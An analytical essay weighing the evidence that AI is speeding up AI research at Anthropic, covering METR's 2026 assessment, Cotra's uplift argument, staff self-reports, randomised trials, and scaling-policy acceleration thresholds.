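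Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or can check when it starts. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

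A delay slows progress only if the developer could otherwise have gone ahead. If the chips or data for Anthropic's next model wouldn't have been ready before January, postponing the run didn't slow progress. Showing that restraint was the limit would require dated records of when everything else was ready and how the reserved chips were used in the meantime. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR could collect such records if Anthropic gave it access.

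## How to read the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up software work and AI research range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Most of them don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. It helps to ask the same four questions about each:

1. What did someone measure? One task, one person's output and a whole company's progress can speed up by very different factors.
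2. What is the baseline? "Twice as fast" depends on which earlier period counts as normal.
3. Who did the measuring, and who supplied the data or could edit the result?
4. How do they know that AI was the cause? Developers were also buying chips and hiring people during the same period.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

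The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The interval reflects only the statistical noise in one version of the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned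 to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, so the wider range of 1.3 to 3 is the one to use in a forecast.

The baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which includes a reader's replot of METR's graph, gives the current trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. If the normal pace was 20, Anthropic has sped up only 1.45-fold, rather than about 1.9-fold.

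METR is a non-profit funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It took no payment for this work, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and might have wanted to look fast. But the evaluators don't seem to have simply found what they expected. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

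A more serious problem is that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and only the weaker part of the evidence for it. METR also says that much of the evidence, even before the redactions, had several plausible interpretations.

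METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI would then account for 0.72 / 1.9, or 38%, of the current pace.

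Besides training compute, a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's judgement deserves more weight because it saw Anthropic's internal figures for staff and compute, but outsiders can't check how it got from those figures to 80%.

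METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. This is the weakest of its findings, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR says it isn't confident in its current view.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

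1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimates that it must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and rounds this to a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes the two are equally important, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress on algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
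3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining the new pace for several months takes still more labour, which brings her to about ten.

The first two steps fit in two short formulas. If overall progress is m times as fast, and compute used to account for a share c of it, efficiency has to grow

s = (m − c) / (1 − c)

times as fast. If labour has a weight w in research, its uplift has to be s^(1/w).

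| Overall speed-up from AI | Compute's share of earlier progress | Labour's weight in research | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9× |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 6× |
| 1.7 (AI's 80% of the acceleration) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6× |
| 1.4 (other companies' models included) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3× |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5× |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 27× |

So before the third step, anything from threefold to 27-fold is consistent with the evidence. The formulas also assume that doubling research effort doubles progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 0.7 instead of 1, the 9 in the top row becomes 23.

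The third step is even more sensitive. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, the return to research is 1 and λ is 1. If efficiency has been growing 2.5 times as fast as normal for two months, sustaining that rate takes an uplift of about 11-fold. After six months it takes more than 30-fold, which is hard to believe, since even Anthropic's staff claim only a 12-fold uplift. If METR is right about the doubling, one of the assumptions is probably wrong. For example, AI might also be making experiments cheaper, or ideas might not be getting harder to find as quickly as past data suggest.

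Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the staff's twelvefold one, but this agreement is weak evidence because reasonable assumptions could have produced a threefold or thirtyfold figure instead.

If compute and researchers were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, but the top row requires it to triple. So if AI labour did double Anthropic's progress, a shortage of chips for experiments limits research less than the pessimistic estimates imply, at least for now.

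### Why the public index looks steady

However, Epoch AI estimates that the best score among all public models on its public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear change in that rate up to September 2026. If AI had doubled the pace of research, one might expect the score to have started rising faster.

Unreleased models could explain part of the difference, because METR included several and Epoch can't score a model it can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. These models came too late to affect Epoch's figures.

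If a company always releases its models three months after finishing them, the public line has the same slope as the internal one but runs three months behind. A constant delay can therefore hide an acceleration only for as long as the delay lasts. To turn an internal rise of 29 points over a year into a public rise of 15, the gap between the company's internal and public models would have to grow by about six months during that year.

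Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this up to September. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress. Infobae reports that newer unreleased models are also why METR's estimate is 1.9, when the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. This difference of 0.2 is a small part of the gap between 1.9 and no acceleration.

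Most of the gap probably comes from comparing one company with the whole industry. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) made this argument in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024. Progress at the public frontier sped up about twofold in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed a speedup of about the same size only in late 2025, and it is visible in Epoch's ordinary index. A company that is catching up with the leader improves faster than the frontier, even if the frontier's pace doesn't change.

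On this view, Anthropic got the gain from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, and coding agents contributed little. The best argument for this is that OpenAI's researchers use coding agents too, so if agents had doubled the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, and so should the public frontier. METR partly agrees: it thinks causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. It believes AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons for thinking so are redacted.

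A third possibility is a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was far above earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that this might simply be because it was a larger model with more training compute, in which case later models could return to a slower trend. It also warned that Anthropic may optimise more for its own benchmarks than for Epoch's. METR's data count against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well.

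These explanations lead to different predictions. Anthropic's models are now at the frontier, so if the company keeps up its pace and its releases, the public index should soon rise much faster than 14 points a year. If reasoning training was the cause, Anthropic should slow down once it has used up that gain. Anthropic's recent pause in general releases makes these predictions harder to test, because it lengthens the delay between internal and public models. Better tests would also help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers METR's evaluations of public models, came out two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, and according to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

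### What companies measure about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that figures like this are unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

Even if the 80% figure is right, it measures how much of the code AI wrote, not how much sooner the work was finished. By Amdahl's law, if writing code took 40% of an engineer's time and now takes none, the engineer works 1.67 times as fast.

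The amount of code engineers produce is slightly better evidence. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eightfold code implies more than a twofold uplift under every standard economic model he tried, if each line is worth as much as before. Colleagues at METR disagree, and apart from Kwa only Claude checked the mathematics. In one simple version, a researcher's output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code doubles output. If the extra lines are so wordy that the real increase is only fourfold, output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

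Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is strong evidence that models have become very good at optimising code against a fixed goal. But the speed-up is measured against the test's starting code, and slow code leaves far more room for improvement than code that already uses half the chips' peak speed.

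In another Anthropic experiment, which comes closer to real research, agents had to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two people working for about a week. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents much more freedom to choose what to do, and those agents wrote two papers that reviewers rejected.

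Anthropic has also tried to measure models' research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Sampling error alone could shift each figure by about eight points either way. More importantly, the test is only useful for comparing models with one another. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that a model has better judgement than a researcher.

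In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", and reported a rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If 26% of the work stopped taking any human time and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the index and concluded, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating this way is risky because the last tasks to automate are usually the hardest.

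OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote that definition and judged for itself whether its system met it. Its own data showed that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

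Naam uses the data OpenAI released in September and updated in November to estimate how long a task can be before its models' success rate falls below 80%. He gets about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, and about nine minutes from similar Google data. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the task length for OpenAI's models grew much more slowly from June to October than the usual extrapolations imply.

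Naam's figures are valuable because they come from real work, but they don't measure how much research has sped up. Researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as models improve, which keeps the success rate down. A model that fails half the time can still save a lot of time if someone can spot the failures quickly. The figures are good evidence that these models can't yet do long research projects alone. That doesn't conflict much with METR's finding, because METR says Anthropic's models speed up research mainly as assistants.

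### How well people judge their own speed-up

The largest estimates come from asking staff. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, staff answering informal Slack polls estimated a gain of about twelvefold from the best internal model, twice what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and an individual's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

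It is often unclear what people mean when they say AI makes them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy if its staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The April article calls a gain that large very unlikely. A person who says "four times" may only mean that coding takes a quarter as long, or that they now do extra jobs that wouldn't have been worth the time without AI.

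The same problem appears in METR's survey of technical workers, who reported a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work but a median threefold gain in speed (METR, 2026). They estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026).

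People can even believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract). The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. In terms of speed, they thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI when they were working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

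That result is now out of date. METR (2025) describes it as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It would be a mistake to quote the 19% figure as evidence about current models. Dividing the twelvefold figure by 1.5 would not produce a measurement either.

By February 2026, METR (2026) had newer data. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The true gain was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. This problem grows as the tools improve, which makes it harder to run the only kind of study that can show cause and effect for individuals.

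### Thresholds for acceleration

Anthropic has made acceleration a formal trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the trigger requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

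Shortly before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. The case for this is good but not conclusive. METR's figure of 1.9 is slightly below 2. Its baseline is also an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. But the policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has already observed, and the condition about the cause requires only plausibility.

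Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was closer to a factor of 2 than its public statement suggested. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the

 speedup could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

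McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis in the coming weeks, including an assessment of where it stands under the policy. Others would find that assessment hard to check because Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold, using an index it maintains and evidence it has redacted.

Thresholds at different companies aren't comparable unless they use the same baseline and speedup multiple. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines its "critical" level of self-improvement as a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

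### What the November finding changes

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if the strength of the feedback loop exceeds 1. In September, Cunningham and colleagues' calibration put that strength at 0.56, and Naam's estimate implied 0.1 to 0.2.

METR's finding doesn't push the estimate past 1. The calibration depends on how much research effort rises for each point on the capability index, and Anthropic's models have gained points faster as well. Suppose the whole of Cotra's tenfold uplift arrived during the year in which AECI rose by 29 points, and that those points are comparable with Epoch's. With labour at half the weight of research, effort rose by the square root of ten, and the strength of the loop is

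6.5 × ln(√10) / 29 = 0.26.

If the tenfold gain applied to all of research, the result would be 0.52.

The staff polls, taken at face value, imply a similar strength. The reported gain doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If those models are ten points apart, which is about four months of progress at the current pace, the strength is 6.5 × ln 2 / 10, or 0.45. For the strength to reach 1, the gain would have had to double within 4.5 points.

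The finding does make the lowest estimates harder to defend, at least for Anthropic. If AI only doubled people's output, and labour had a weight of one third, research effort would have risen by 26%, which can't explain algorithms improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. So if METR is right about both the pace and the cause, the loop is probably stronger than the top of Naam's range, though still well short of sustaining itself.

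The calculation assumes a return to research of 1. Using the highest published estimate, 2.1, raises the 0.26 to 0.54 and the 0.52 to 1.08, so only the most generous combination exceeds 1. If the loop is above 1, progress should keep speeding up. The scores since October 2025 fit a straight line about as well as any other curve, but they cover one year and only a handful of models, so they can't yet show whether the loop is above 1.
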